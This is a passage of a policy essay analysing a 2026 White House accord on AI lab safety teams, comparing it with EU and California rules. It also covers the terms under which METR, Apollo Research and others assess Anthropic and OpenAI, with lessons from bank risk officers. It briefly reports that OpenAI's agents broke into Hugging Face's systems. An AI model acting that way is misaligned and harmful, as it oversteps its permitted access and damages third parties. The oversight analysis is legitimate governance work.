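*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for completing any of their work.

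| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Developers that sign | Large developers | Six companies that signed |
| Is a team required? | No, but executives must have defined duties | No | Yes |
| Independence | The executive who monitors risk can't run research or products | Protects individuals who report dangers | Reports go to an independent board committee |
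| Budget and staff | "Appropriate" resources | Nothing | Nothing |
| Penalty | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

The Accord uses the strong word "empower" but specifies no budget, headcount or right to stop a launch. The best protection it offers is the board committee, because a team that reports to directors can complain to them if executives ignore it.

The team's job is also narrower than it sounds. A team that checks whether controls are "operating as intended" resembles a bank's internal auditors more than its risk department. If Anthropic intends a filter to block requests about biological weapons, the team can test whether the filter does so. It doesn't have to ask whether the company should have trained the model or what the next model will be able to do, so a company could close all its foresight teams and still fully meet the Accord's terms.

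Most of the six already have staff who do this sort of work, so they may only have to name an existing group to form a team by 31 December. OpenAI could presumably count the safety specialists under Saachi Jain, whether or not it disbanded Preparedness.

Nobody can enforce the Accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump praised the industry's "self-policing". Duball also mentions a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the problem, and an internal team formed under the Accord might have raised the same concerns and also been ignored.

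Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued in response to the Accord that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the harm. Liability could help a risk team indirectly. Once people can sue over a break-in, as a group of plaintiffs has sued OpenAI, a warning that managers ignored becomes evidence against the company. This gives managers a reason to act on written warnings, but also to discourage staff from writing them.

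### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies had begun letting outsiders work inside them before the dates in the Accord. The terms of that work matter because an assessor who can't publish is in much the same position as an internal team.

In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they got company equipment, workspace and internal tools. METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require narrow redactions. These terms are better than those for METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic had the right to block that review. The assessors from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture have less access and weaker rights to publish.

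OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour), and Transluce and Goodfire (which study how models work internally). Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

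Delays can do more damage than they seem to when models change quickly. If a company replaces its best model every three months and an assessor publishes two months late, the findings apply to the current model for only one month. A request for delay isn't a veto, though, and some delays are justified, such as those that give engineers time to fix a security hole before the assessor describes it.

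Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment show that readers can lose important evidence even when an assessor is free to publish its conclusions. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. It also added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but wrote that some gaps were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted content. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about what it meant.

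How much they should trust it depends on METR's independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Six people who use Anthropic's computers in its offices depend on the company operationally to some extent, though it's hard to see how else they could get the same access.

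SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

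The essay is partly a response to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had compared embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Gyges is right that the comparison makes METR's position look stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for the state. A bank can't send them home or decide what they may see, and their agencies can order it to stop a practice, whereas METR has no such powers or protections.

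But unlike examiners, who mostly have to keep their findings confidential, METR can tell the public what it thinks. A public warning could alarm customers and investors, particularly when Anthropic is preparing to sell shares. It would be an imprecise tool, though, and METR could probably use it only once or twice before Anthropic reconsidered the arrangement.

Legal authority and a large staff don't guarantee success either. In 2012 the New York Times reported that about 110 people from two federal agencies worked inside JPMorgan Chase, but none were in the offices of the unit whose trades were then losing the bank billions of dollars. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, made a similar point about the METR arrangement, saying that expertise and tests that others can repeat matter as well as access. The value of an agreed scope like OpenAI's depends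 on how well the people who set it predict where problems will arise.

### Do requirements produce teams for show?

A company required to have a risk team can comply with a weak one. This is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. A legal duty strengthens the incentive for it, because the firm must then show a team to inspectors as well as customers.

The Federal Reserve's rules required Silicon Valley Bank to have a chief risk officer, but it went without one for about eight months in 2022. That year, when the bank's models showed that it was breaking its own limits on interest-rate risk, managers changed the models' assumptions. The bank had a chief risk officer again by the time it failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds.

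A required team could even do harm. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, covers 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010. After appointing chief risk officers, banks tended to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that worried regulators. The sociologists suggest that the risk officers promoted these products to raise returns within the rules, and that other executives became less careful once someone else was responsible for risk.

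This seems to contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, who looked at similar banks over the same years. But Pernell and her colleagues mainly examined whether a bank had appointed a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli examined how much standing the risk function had. Both could be right if a risk officer with a title but little power makes colleagues complacent, while one with high rank and an attentive board restrains them. If so, the worst kind of rule requires a company to create a post but lets it decide everything else.

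That is a fair description of the Accord's internal team. The EU code avoids part of the problem by making the head of research or products responsible for a risk while someone else monitors it, so neither can assume the other is handling it.

The objection is weaker as an argument against having any requirement. Silicon Valley Bank might have been no safer if it had been free to abolish the risk officer's job. Meta has automated much of the privacy review work required by an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, but it hasn't been able to drop the reviews. Even a hollow team has staff and procedures that a later executive can strengthen, which is quicker than starting again after a disaster.

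Requirements have another advantage for AI developers that is less clear from banks' experience. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because its competitors had made no such promise. A shared requirement removes that excuse, at least among the companies it covers. The Accord can't do this well because a company that finds it burdensome can stop complying.

Lawmakers who wanted to protect a team's influence could copy the European rule on removing a bank's head of risk. Such a rule would have required OpenAI's board to approve moving Aleksander Mądry out of Preparedness in 2024, and Dylan Scandinaro two years later. The directors might well have agreed both times, but an executive would have had to explain the decision to people who weren't responsible for the next launch, and the head of the team would have had a chance to disagree in front of them.
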